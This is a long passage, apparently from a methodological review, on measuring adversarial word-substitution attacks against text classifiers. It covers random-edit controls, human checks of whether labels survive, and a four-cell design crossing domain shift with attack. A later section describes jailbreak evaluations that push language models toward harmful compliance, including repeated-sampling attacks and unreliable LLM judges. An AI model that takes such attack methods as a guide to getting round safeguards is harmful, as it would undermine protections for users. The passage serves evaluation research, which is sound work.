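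| LSTM, IMDb | 83.1% | 64.7% | 3.2% | 18.4 | 61.5 | 23% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 94.9% | 87.2% | 68.9% | 7.7 | 18.3 | 30% |
| CNN, SST-2 | 84.0% | 71.8% | 50.3% | 12.2 | 21.5 | 36% |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 85.2% | 73.4% | 48.5% | 11.8 | 24.9 | 32% |

Random edits lowered accuracy in every row, but choosing the synonym lowered it more. The LSTM lost 18.4 points on IMDb to random edits, and an experiment without the control would have counted that whole loss as vulnerability to attack.

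The percentages in the last column depend on the attack as well as the model. GENETIC, a stronger attack in the same paper that searches over combinations of edits, reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 to 40.8%. The 7.7 points lost to random edits are 14% of the total loss under GENETIC, instead of 30% under the weaker attack, so the loss in points is the more stable figure to report.

The match isn't perfect. The two attacks share a cap on edits but may make different numbers of edits in a given text. The unedited IMDb accuracy comes from the full test set, while the attacks used a random 2,000 of its reviews, which adds a sampling error of less than a percentage point. Mozes and colleagues also edited only the texts that the model had classified correctly, so random edits had no chance to correct the model's errors. This makes the random-edit loss somewhat larger than if they had edited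 every text.

*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) also reports a random baseline, alongside an attack called PWWS, which ranks words by their importance to the model and by how much damage their most harmful synonym does. On IMDB, an undefended LSTM's accuracy was 88.8% without an attack, 80.6% under random substitution and 26.3% under PWWS. Across three datasets and three types of network, random substitution lowered the accuracy of undefended models by 4.3 to 12.3 points, while PWWS lowered it by 26.0 to 74.1 points.

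The LSTM in this experiment lost 8.2 points to random edits of film reviews, less than half of the 18.4 that Mozes and colleagues found for theirs. The networks differed, and so did the rules for choosing and replacing words. An experimenter therefore can't subtract another paper's random-edit loss from the adversarial remainder. Transfer would account for 26.8 of the 35.0 points if the book model lost 8.2 points to random edits of magazine reviews, but only 16.6 if it lost 18.4.

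### One random draw or many

In Wang and Wang's experiment, "random" means that the program keeps substituting random synonyms until the model gives a wrong answer. This is an inefficient search rather than a single random edit, because the program uses the model's answers to decide when to stop.

The distinction can matter a great deal. Suppose that a single random edit has a probability $p$ of breaking a text and that the experimenter makes $k$ independent attempts. The probability that at least one succeeds is

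$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 10% and $k$ is 10, it is 65%. The same ten edited versions of each text would give a random-edit loss of 10% of the correct answers if the experimenter averaged over them, and 65% if a single failure were enough. (This assumes that every text is equally fragile. If some texts break easily and others hardly ever, repeated attempts gain less.)

Berger and colleagues compare one pass of random edits with repeated passes. Even the one-pass version consults the model, because it keeps a random word only if it makes the correct answer less likely, and it stops when the model's answer changes. They also tried always choosing the closest permitted word, or always the farthest. The figures below are for the short film reviews. "Greedy" is a search that tries the available replacements and takes the most damaging one.

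| Method | Success with strict filters | Success with no filters | Words changed with no filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one pass | 11.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% |
| Random, repeated passes | 17.3% | 98.7% | 37.5% |
| Closest word | 11.1% | 55.5% | 30.0% |
| Farthest word | 12.3% | 78.3% | 27.1% |
| Greedy search | 20.6% | 100.0% | 9.2% |

Berger and colleagues conclude that sophisticated searches add little on these benchmarks. This is reasonable for attack success, but the table is a poor guide to how much damage editing alone does. Without filters, one pass of random edits succeeded about two thirds as often as the greedy search, but it changed half the words in a review, while the greedy search changed about one in eleven. If both made the same number of edits, the gap in success would almost certainly be much wider.

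With strict filters, random choice did more than half as well as the greedy search while changing a similar share of words (11.9% against 9.6%), probably because there were few candidates. Words with any permitted replacement have an average of only 2.63, so a random pick will often match the greedy search's choice. A small $R - A$ can therefore mean that the attacker had few options, rather than that the model handles edited text badly in general.

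The methods in the "closest" and "farthest" rows don't use the model to rank replacements, yet their success rates without filters differ by 22.8 points. An attack that tends to pick distant synonyms will do more damage than random draws from the same list partly because its edits are bigger. An experimenter can remove that effect, and make the control fairer, by matching the random replacements to the attack's in similarity as well as number.

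### The worst of several sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) measured the effect of selection with a different kind of edit. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Their attacks add a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph and change nothing else.

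A program writes the sentence by changing the question's nouns, adjectives, names and numbers to make a different question, choosing a fake answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. The question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" might lead to "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, giving up to five versions, and three more remove any that are ungrammatical or contradict the true answer.

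AddOneSent adds one of the surviving sentences at random, without querying any model. AddSent tries all of them on the evaluated model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Both attacks add one sentence from the same set, so the gap between their scores isolates the effect of using the model's answers to choose it.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen models and scored them by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The models averaged 75.4 on the original paragraphs and 36.4 under AddSent. Their published scores under AddOneSent, which requires no access to the model, average 46.6. About three quarters of the 39-point drop therefore occurred under AddOneSent, and AddSent's selection of the worst sentence for each model added the other 10.2 points. This extra loss ranged from 7.2 to 12.7 points across the models.

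AddOneSent is only a partial random-edit control, because Jia and Liang designed its sentences to resemble the question, expecting shared words to fool models. The 28.8-point loss combines the effect of that resemblance with any loss that adding a sentence of any kind would cause. Separating the two would require a further control that adds an unrelated sentence of similar length.

Jia and Liang's test on people shows how selecting the worst result can exaggerate a weakness. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. They attribute much of the larger drop to ordinary mistakes. AddSent takes the worst of up to five results, and if five groups of people answer even the same question, one of them may well get it wrong. A reader who makes mistakes at random on 5% of questions would make at least one in five independent attempts about 23% of the time.

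Selection thus lowered people's accuracy by 9.7 points, almost as much as it lowered the models', but not necessarily for the same reason. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text makes no random errors, so its extra loss must come from differences between the sentences. A language model that samples its answers does make random errors, so its worst-of-five score will include some bad luck. Running the same unedited text five times and keeping the worst answer would show how much accuracy the model loses to chance.

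Scores on these attacks also depend on how accurate the model was before the attack. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) attributes its best results on both attacks largely to higher accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Is edited text just another domain?

The distinction between domain shift and adversarial attack might seem artificial if adversarial editing simply moves text into an unfamiliar domain. Li and colleagues treat both as distribution shifts. They describe an attack as drawing its texts from a distribution around the original, with the attack method determining the shape of that distribution.

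There is good evidence that edited text is measurably unfamiliar. Mozes and colleagues counted how often each replaced word and its replacement occurred in the training data. In all four attacks they tested, the replacements were on average much rarer than the original words. The table shows the results for attacks on RoBERTa with IMDb reviews. The paper reports the average natural log of the frequencies, and the third column converts the difference into a ratio.

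| Attack | Average log frequency, old words → new words | New words rarer by a factor of about | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | 7.6 → 3.4 | 67 | 87.3% |
| PRIORITIZED | 7.6 → 3.6 | 55 | 41.5% |
| GENETIC | 6.5 → 3.7 | 16 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 → 4.4 | 12 | 41.0% |

Word rarity can't explain most of the accuracy loss, because RANDOM changed word frequency the most but reduced accuracy the least, and the reverse was true of PWWS. On SST-2, RANDOM again reduced accuracy the least, even though its drop in word frequency was at least as large as any other attack's.

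Rare words seem to help an attacker. When Mozes and colleagues replaced rare words in the PWWS examples with more common synonyms, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 75.4%. This doesn't prove that rarity caused the errors, since the replacement will often undo the attack's edit. In one example, PWWS had changed "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the replacement changed it back. In preliminary tests, attacks that could use only words as frequent as the originals did much worse, but they also had fewer words to choose from.

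Random edits can undo an attack, whereas they should make matters worse if adversarial edits did harm only by making text odd. Wang and colleagues used TextFooler to attack 1,000 news articles that a CNN had classified correctly. Replacing 40% of the words in the attacked articles with a meaningless "unknown" marker restored the right answer for about half of them, and accuracy on the unattacked articles stayed above 90% under the same treatment. Random synonyms worked even better. The attack evidently relied on a particular combination of words, which the random changes broke up. This was probably easier because TextFooler stops at its first success, which leaves examples only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

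An adversarial edit is a distribution shift by definition, but calling it one doesn't separate the harm caused by unfamiliar text from the harm caused by the attack's selection of edits. Datta's use of Ben-David and colleagues' bound has the same limitation, because it combines both causes in a single distance.

One could try to repair this by applying the bound twice, from books to ordinary magazine reviews and then from ordinary to edited magazine reviews. With error rates written as 1 minus accuracy, and ignoring the small mismatch between $U$ and $M$,

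$$1-U \le (1-O) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(\text{books},\text{magazines}) + \lambda_1$$

$$1-A \le (1-U) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(\text{magazines},\text{edited magazines}) + \lambda_2$$

For the book model, the distance and $\lambda$ terms must then add up to at least 0.135 in the first line and 0.350 in the second. These are the shift part and the adversarial remainder, which we already had from subtracting the accuracies. The bound only implies that the terms on the right are large enough to allow the observed losses. They could be much larger, and the second line does not distinguish a chosen edit from a careless one.

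Estimating the distances independently wouldn't separate the accuracy lost to domain shift from the accuracy lost to attack either. An experimenter could train a classifier to tell edited reviews from unedited ones and use its accuracy as a measure of distance. But random edits that insert very rare words might be as easy to recognise as adversarial edits, and so receive a similar distance, while reducing the evaluated model's accuracy far less. In a direct attack, the edited texts also depend on the model under attack, so each model faces a different "domain" and the distances aren't comparable between models.

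## Whether the correct answer survives the attack

After-attack accuracy compares a model's answer on the edited text with the label of the original text. This comparison is valid only if the edits don't change the correct answer. If they turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a model that classifies the new version correctly will answer "negative". The evaluation will count this as an error and add it to the adversarial remainder.

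In one of Datta's examples, the attack changes a "clever, insightful, and wicked film" to a "sane, thoughtful, and wicked flick". This is still praise, so the baby-product model made a real mistake when it switched from positive to negative. The error is more doubtful for the workout DVD that went from "very good" to "awfully okay". A reader could fairly call the edited review lukewarm or even negative, but "negative" still counts as an error. Other attacks reverse the meaning outright. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which the acting in a film goes from "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". The classifier's answer changed from negative to positive, and the attack program recorded this as a success.

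A random-edit control doesn't remove this problem. Random synonyms will sometimes reverse a review's meaning, but a search for edits that flip a surrogate's answer is more likely to do so, because one reliable way to change a good classifier's answer is to change the meaning of the text. Any other competent classifier will also change its answer on a reversed review, so the reversal looks just like adversarial transfer and adds to $R - A$, the loss counted as the effect of the attacker's choice of edits.

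### What people make of edited text

Asthana and colleagues ran twelve attacks on versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet trained on six datasets of sentiment or abusive comments. They kept only the attacks that changed the model's answer. Five crowdworkers then rated each of 5,581 edited texts from 1 to 5 for positive sentiment or toxicity. For a positive or negative text, the label survived if the median rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original label. By this rule, 67.6% of labels survived, with little difference between attacks on BERT (68.9%), XLNet (68.6%) and RoBERTa (65.4%).

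The type of task mattered much more. About 81% of labels survived in the three datasets of abusive comments, but only 48.3% to 52.4% in the three sentiment datasets. This is probably because a comment is still insulting when one rude word replaces another, but a short review's verdict can depend on a single adjective.

Some of the lost labels in the sentiment figures are from texts that people found neutral, because a median of exactly 3 counted as a loss for any positive or negative text. The figures therefore don't show that attacks reversed half of the texts. Asthana and colleagues also don't report how often raters recovered the labels of unedited texts, and people disagree with dataset labels even without edits.

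In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people whether short texts from three sentiment datasets were positive or negative. Some texts were unedited, and others had been edited by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of the unedited texts and 71.86% of the edited ones, so about two fifths of the disagreement on edited texts would probably have occurred without any attack.

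We can use the two percentages to estimate the share of labels that flipped, $c$. Suppose that people misread edited and unedited texts equally often, and that every label either survived or flipped. Then

$$0.7186 = 0.8878\,(1-c) + 0.1122\,c$$

which gives a $c$ of about 22%. The true share may be lower, because participants also found the edited texts less clear, and some of their answers may reflect confusion rather than a changed verdict.

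The two studies' results differ sharply for the word-substitution attack by Jin and colleagues, which both tested. People gave the original label to 85.9% of its texts in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, but only 41% to 43% of its film reviews kept their original label in TCAB. The neutral option on TCAB's scale and careless rating may each explain part of the gap. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, report that in a test run many crowdworkers agreed that replacing a word with its opposite, such as "good" with "bad", preserved the meaning. The researchers then rewrote the instructions.

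In their main study, Hauser and colleagues tested whether attacks preserve meaning, rather than whether they preserve the label. They took word swaps from four attacks on BERT and had ten workers rate each swap on a seven-point scale. When workers saw the swaps in context, between 3% and 24% scored above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the swap preserves the meaning), depending on the attack. They then counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If each swap is independently valid with probability $p$, an attack with $i$ swaps is valid with probability $p^i$. At 24%, that is 5.8% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of swaps in each attack, they concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

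This differs from the share of correct labels that changed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes an attacked film review in which "ride" becomes "motorbike". That swap changes the meaning but gives no reason to change the label, although another swap in the same review, from "riveting" to "baffling", does give a reason. An edit can also preserve the meaning and change the correct label. Morris and colleagues note that replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.

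Morris and colleagues collected ten human ratings for each of 100 successful examples per combination of attack and dataset. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers proposed. They also warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

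Some smaller checks have produced more favourable results. For *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers judged samples of 100 edited prompts and found at least 85% acceptable. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021), five film fans classified edited film reviews, and 77.78% of those from the paper's own attack kept their label, at least 10% more than for two competing attacks. Results vary so widely between studies that the validity rate of one attack is a poor basis for judging another.

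### How much label changes could explain

It's still useful to know how much a given rate could matter. In a two-class task, a model that gets a flipped text wrong by the old label gets it right by the new one, and vice versa. Let $A$ be the measured accuracy, $c$ the share of edited texts whose label flipped, and $k$ the share of all edited texts that flipped but still got the old answer. The accuracy against the correct new labels is then

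$$A^* = A + c - 2k$$

This is highest when $k$ is zero, that is, when the model gave the new answer on every flipped text. The book model's measured accuracy on edited magazine reviews was 0.395. In TCAB's attacks on BERT, 31% of labels did not survive. If the same share had flipped in the magazine reviews, the book model's true accuracy could have been as high as $0.395 + 0.31 = 0.705$. That is only 4 points below its unperturbed accuracy of 0.745, so flipped labels could account for nearly all of the 35-point remainder. This calculation combines Datta's scores with a rate from other attacks, and it appears in neither paper.

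The true accuracy could be at most 0.705. Reaching that would require the book model to be right about every review whose correct answer the attack flipped, but only 57.2% of the others ($0.395/0.69$). Nothing suggests that a model would do so much better on the flipped reviews. If the flips were unrelated to whether the model gave the old answer, $k$ would be $0.31 \times 0.395$ and the true accuracy about 0.46. At the other extreme, if the model gave the old answer on every flipped review, the true accuracy would be 0.085.

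The calculation also assumes that the attack either preserves a review's correct label or flips it. If 31% of the reviews had instead become neutral or unintelligible, they would have no correct answer in a two-class task and would best be excluded. The book model's accuracy on the remaining reviews could then be at most 57.2%.

Another approach is to ask how many labels would have to flip to explain the whole remainder. In the extreme case the answer is 35%. But suppose the book model classified the edited reviews as accurately as the unedited ones, whether or not their labels had flipped. It would then score 0.745 against the old labels on the reviews that hadn't flipped and 0.255 on those that had:

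$$0.745\,(1-c) + 0.255\,c = 0.395$$

This requires a $c$ of 71%, far above the rate in either study for any of the larger groups of texts. Label changes alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but they could well account for several points of it.

The 31% is a poor match for Datta's reviews because it averages sentiment with abusive comments. In TCAB's film reviews, nearly half of the labels did not survive, and using that rate would raise the upper limit to about 0.88, higher than the book model's accuracy on unedited magazine reviews. The 22% estimated from Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey would lower the limit to about 0.61. Datta's attack could invalidate labels at a higher rate than either, since it is allowed to edit up to 40% of the words in a review. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and label validity.

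Datta could settle whether the attack changed the correct labels by having people relabel the edited magazine reviews. There are probably about 384, so five raters per review would mean fewer than 2,000 judgments. The raters shouldn't know the original labels, and they should also see some unedited reviews, to show how often they disagree with the dataset's labels when nothing has been changed.

### Stricter constraints and human filtering

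A common proposal is to forbid edits that change the meaning, and Morris and colleagues tried this with Jin and colleagues' attack. They used human ratings to set higher minimum similarities, 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the old and new sentence, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the results for attacks on BERT models. SNLI is a sentence-pair benchmark like MNLI, and Morris and colleagues did not collect ratings for either.

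| Dataset | Meaning preserved, 1 to 5 (original → stricter) | Attack success (original → stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Stricter constraints improved the edits but sharply reduced attack success, mostly because of the word-similarity threshold. Removing that threshold raised success back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar checker raised it by less than 2 points.

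The human studies suggest that some of the lost successes were valid, and that BERT is not robust to valid attacks. If 85.9% of this attack's successes keep their label, as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, then removing the invalid ones should reduce success on IMDB from 85.0% to about 73%. Even TCAB's much lower figure of 41% would leave about 35%. The stricter attack succeeded on only 13.9%, so the constraints probably also blocked many edits that people would have said preserved the label. Hauser and colleagues make a similar criticism, and in their data people accepted some swaps well below Morris and colleagues' thresholds.

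Hauser and colleagues also found a less drastic repair. The standard attack compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original, so a series of small changes can add up to a large change in meaning. Comparing with the original at the same threshold reduced attack success from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. Moderately tighter thresholds (0.8 for words and 0.9 for whole texts) reduced it to 7.5% and 11.1%.

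Automatic similarity scores can't guarantee that a label survives, because a sentence and its opposite may differ by only one word and still score as highly similar. In Hauser and colleagues' study, people accepted only 3% of the swaps from an attack that required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936.

The alternative is to generate many edited texts and have people remove the bad ones. For the benchmark Adversarial GLUE, Wang and colleagues kept an example only if at least four of five annotators gave it the original text's label. Only about 10% of the generated examples passed. Models still did badly on the final benchmark, so invalid labels can't fully explain why attacks succeed.

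Human filtering also changes which reviews the scores cover, and the reviews that remain may be ones whose verdict was unusually clear before the attack. As with any other filter, the matched baseline and the random-edit accuracy must therefore come from the originals of those same reviews.

### When a judge replaces the label

In the tests described so far, the model chooses from a short list of answers, and the evaluator only has to check its choice against a label. There is no such label when the model writes free text, as in a safety test where an attacker tries to make a language model comply with a harmful request and the evaluator has to decide whether each response complies. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model, called a judge. Language models now audit labels too. For *S1-Evo* (2026), three of them checked 400 attacked texts and rated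 96.75% of the correct answers as unchanged.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' ratings with human labels on 6,642 responses from four language models under several attacks. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the rest. The scale ran from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. Labellers rated whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work.

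Four judges from earlier research did little better than guessing on a subset of 2,746 responses with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. On responses to unmodified harmful requests, one judge was 45% accurate for one model and 58% for another. Changing the score at which a response counts as harmful wouldn't fix this. For one judge and one model, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

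The paper attributes these failures to three kinds of shift. Attacks can make a model produce garbled text unlike the responses on which developers validated the judge. Each model also has its own writing style, and some topics, such as subtle propaganda, may be harder to judge than others. The judge therefore undergoes a domain shift at the same time as the model it evaluates.

This can create an attack effect from nothing. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful responses, $t$ the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The measured share is

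$$m = h\,t + (1-h)\,f$$

Suppose 20% of responses are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them, with or without an attack. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of ordinary harmless responses, the measured share of harmful responses is 22%. If it wrongly flags 30% of harmless responses garbled by an attack, the measured share rises to 42%. The 20-point increase comes entirely from the judge's higher error rate on harmless responses.

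*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. In the invented example, precision is 82% without the attack and 43% with it, and the corrected rate is 18% in both cases, so the apparent effect disappears. The corrected rate is still 2 points too low because precision does not account for harmful responses the judge missed.

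Correcting for the judge's precision can reverse a ranking on real data. One attack samples up to 10,000 responses per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. With so many attempts, even a rare false alarm by the judge becomes likely, just as a rare failure does with repeated random edits. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the correction.

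By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm, which fits the counts.) The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request rather than stopping at the first. If each flagged response has an independent 22% chance of being truly harmful, five will include at least one harmful response about 71% of the time.

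The researchers first ran another judge over all the responses, and people labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful, so the near-chance accuracy applies to hard cases rather than to all responses. If an attack produced 900 plain refusals that a judge always classified correctly and 100 flagged responses that it classified correctly half the time, its overall accuracy would be 95%. Every harmless response in the labelled set had been wrongly flagged by the first judge, which makes other judges with similar weaknesses look worse than they would on a random sample. Since nobody labelled the unflagged responses, the study can't show how many harmful ones the first judge missed. The researchers also left out proprietary models, so the results may not apply to the strongest current judges.

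Adding more judges doesn't reliably help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some types of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about label audits in which several language models agree, although those audits measure something different.

A better repair is to have people label a random sample of responses, both flagged and unflagged, separately for each domain and for text with and without an attack. That provides an estimate of $t$ and $f$ in each condition, and the true share of harmful responses follows from rearranging the earlier equation:

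$$h = \frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

The correction only works if the judge reliably distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones. If it flags 55% of the harmful responses and 50% of the harmless ones, the correction's denominator is 0.05, so a 1-point error in the measured share becomes a 20-point error in the corrected share. A judge that close to chance is no use even if the evaluator knows its error rates exactly, and it would be better to rely on the human sample alone.

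## Crossing domain and attack in a four-cell design

The original, unperturbed and after-attack accuracies show the attack's effect only on other-domain text. The book model lost 35.0 points when the attacker edited magazine reviews, but the same attack might have lowered its accuracy just as much on book reviews. Checking this requires one more score, the same-domain attack accuracy $H$, which is the evaluated model's accuracy on edited text from its home domain. With $H$, there is one score for each combination of domain and editing.

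| | Unedited text | Attacked text |
|---|---|---|
| Home domain | Original accuracy, $O$ | Same-domain attack accuracy, $H$ |
| Other domain | Unperturbed accuracy, $U$ | After-attack accuracy, $A$ |

The attack costs $O-H$ at home and $U-A$ in the other domain. The difference between these costs is the interaction:

$$I = (U-A)-(O-H)$$

If $I$ is zero, the total loss is the sum of the loss from domain shift and the loss from the attack. If $I$ is positive, the attack lowers accuracy more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text, and if $I$ is negative, it lowers accuracy less. Rearranging the four scores gives $I = (H-A)-(O-U)$, so a positive interaction also means that changing the domain lowers accuracy more when the text has been attacked.

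### The book model's fourth score

Datta calls $H$ "intra-attack accuracy" and measured it at 0.525 for the book model, 0.570 for the magazine model and 0.632 for the baby-product model. The accuracy losses and interactions below are calculated from the published accuracies and do not appear in the paper.

| Evaluated model | Other domain | Attack cost at home (points) | Attack cost in other domain (points) | Interaction (points) |
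|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Magazine | 35.5 | 35.0 | −0.5 |
| Book | Baby | 35.5 | 32.8 | −2.7 |
| Book | DVD | 35.5 | 22.5 | −13.0 |
| Magazine | Book | 39.0 | 35.8 | −3.2 |
| Magazine | Baby | 39.0 | 33.0 | −6.0 |
| Magazine | DVD | 39.0 | 29.7 | −9.3 |
| Baby | Magazine | 25.8 | 26.4 | +0.6 |
| Baby | Book | 25.8 | 25.9 | +0.1 |
| Baby | DVD | 25.8 | 26.6 | +0.8 |

When the book model was tested on magazine reviews, the losses from domain shift and attack were nearly additive. On DVD reviews, the attack lowered accuracy by 13.0 points less than it did in the model's own domain. The attack did not cause an appreciably larger loss in the other domain in any of the nine combinations.

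Datta notes that after-attack accuracy is lower than both unperturbed and same-domain attack accuracy, and concludes that the joint shift is worse than either shift alone. This holds in all nine combinations, but any two shifts that each lower accuracy would produce the same result even without interacting. For example, a model that starts at 90% and loses 10 points to the domain shift and 20 to the attack ends at 60%, which is lower than the 80% it would have after the domain shift alone or the 70% after the attack alone.

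An interaction also includes the sampling error of all four scores. With each score based on about 400 reviews, its standard error is about 4.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 8 points for magazines and from −22 to −4 for DVDs. The magazine estimate is nearly additive, but the true interaction for magazines could be sizeable in either direction.

A bigger worry is that the paper's accuracies conflict with its transfer losses. If the transfer losses are right, the book model's unperturbed accuracy was 0.880 on magazine reviews and 0.809 on DVD reviews, and the interactions become +13.0 and +3.3 points. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on which figures are right.

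### Shares that depend on the order

The three-accuracy comparison goes from ordinary book reviews to ordinary DVD reviews, and then to edited DVD reviews. It could just as well go by way of edited book reviews:

$$O-A=(O-H)+(H-A)$$

The total drop for DVDs is 45.9 points either way, but the split changes.

| Order | Loss assigned to shift (points) | Loss assigned to attack (points) |
|---|---|---|
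| Domain changes first | 23.4 | 22.5 |
| Attack comes first | 10.4 | 35.5 |
| Average of both orders | 16.9 | 29.0 |

Domain shift accounts for 51% of the accuracy drop if it is counted first and 23% if it is counted last. The difference is 13.0 accuracy points, which is the size of the interaction. For magazine reviews, the order hardly matters, since the loss attributed to domain shift is either 13.5 or 13.0 points.

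Averaging over the orders gives the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint effect. It's a reasonable convention when there is no reason to prefer one order, but it doesn't identify a true split. The interaction can be negative, for example, when the model misclassifies some reviews under either change alone. Those reviews count only once in the combined loss, and averaging divides them equally between the two causes.

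For a developer, it may be more useful to start from the worst cell and ask what each repair would gain. If the DVD figures carried over exactly, removing the attack alone would recover 22.5 points, and removing the unfamiliarity alone would recover 10.4. The remaining 13.0 would come back only if the developer fixed both. (This treats edited book reviews as a stand-in for edited DVD reviews that the model had trained on, which is a rough approximation.)

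### Points, shares and log-odds

Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. Subtracting accuracies assumes that an equally strong attack breaks the same number of reviews per hundred in both domains. Comparing ratios of accuracies assumes that it breaks the same share of the reviews the model first classified correctly. A third scale is log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for an accuracy $p$, where a fall from 95% to 90% is larger than a fall from 60% to 55% because it doubles the error rate.

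Each assumption predicts a different after-attack accuracy for the book model, given how much the attack lowered its accuracy in its own domain. These predictions are again calculated from Datta's scores.

| Reviews | Same loss in points | Same share lost | Same loss in log-odds | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 0.390 | 0.444 | 0.306 | 0.395 |
| Baby | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.285 | 0.398 |
| DVD | 0.291 | 0.385 | 0.216 | 0.421 |

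The interaction is positive when the actual score is below the prediction. On magazine reviews it is −0.5 in points and −0.39 in log-odds, but the attack broke 47.0% of the correct answers there against 40.3% in the home domain, a positive interaction of 6.6 percentage points. So one can correctly conclude from the same four scores that the attack does slightly less damage on magazine reviews and that it succeeds more often there. Points measure the extra errors, while the share of correct answers broken measures the attacker's success rate. Log-odds are appropriate if edits shift the model's evidence by a constant amount, but there is no particular reason to believe that they do here.

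If the accuracies are right, the DVD interaction is negative on all three scales, but some other scale could still remove it. An interaction remains under every rescaling only if an effect changes direction, for example if an attack lowers accuracy in-domain and raises it out of domain.

Floor effects can create a negative interaction in points even when an attack succeeds at nearly the same rate in both domains. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, attacked a BERT model trained on the sentence-pair benchmark SNLI, and used MNLI as the other domain. TextFooler, the direct word-substitution attack, succeeded on 96.5% of the SNLI examples that BERT had got right and on 94.8% of the MNLI ones. These rates imply that accuracy fell from 89.6% to 3.1% on SNLI and from 73.4% to 3.8% on MNLI, which gives an interaction of −16.8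 points. The drop was smaller on MNLI because BERT had fewer correct answers to lose there, not because unfamiliar text protected it. If an attack reduces both scores to zero, the interaction is $U-O$, the shift part with its sign reversed, for any model.

A milder floor effect may influence the DVD result. The book model was 38.0 points above chance on book reviews but only 14.6 points above on DVD reviews, so its accuracy on DVD reviews had much less room to fall before reaching chance when the wording was garbled.

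### Is the home attack the same attack?

The interaction can be interpreted only if the attacker followed the same procedure in both domains. Datta defines the home attack as one where the attacker and the evaluated model share a domain, but doesn't say whether the attacker trained a separate surrogate on book reviews or used the book model itself.

If the attack directly targeted the book model, the attacker would have kept only reviews that the model classified correctly. The matched baseline would then be 1.0, and the attack would have lowered in-domain accuracy by 47.5 points instead of 35.5. However, the score of 0.525 suggests that the attacker used a separate surrogate. The editing loop in the appendix stops only when the attacked model gives a wrong answer, so a direct attack should have left accuracy near zero, though the loop may have had a limit that the appendix omits.

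Even with a separate surrogate, moving from the home attack to the DVD attack changes both the reviews being edited and the surrogate's training data from books to DVDs. The smaller loss on DVD reviews could mean that the book model's remaining correct answers there are harder to break, or that a DVD surrogate is poor at predicting which edits will fool a book model. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could use a book surrogate to edit DVD reviews and a DVD surrogate to edit book reviews.

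### Why the fourth cell is often missing

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, point out that work on domain generalisation usually reports accuracy in the training domain and in other domains, whereas work on adversarial robustness reports accuracy in the training domain with and without an attack. Neither practice measures accuracy on attacked text from another domain. Li and colleagues likewise found that earlier studies typically examined the two subjects separately.

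Research on detecting AI-generated text also studies domain shift and adversarial attack separately. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a detector trained on nine of ten domains performed much worse on the tenth than on in-distribution text. *WaveDetect* (2026) treats robustness to attacks on in-distribution text and generalisation to unseen domains as separate research questions. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), fine-tuned detectors had an AUC of at least 0.994 on in-distribution text, but all of them got worse under domain shift. According to the paper, the field's most critical open challenge is closing that gap, particularly for text disguised as human writing.

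### A study with all four cells

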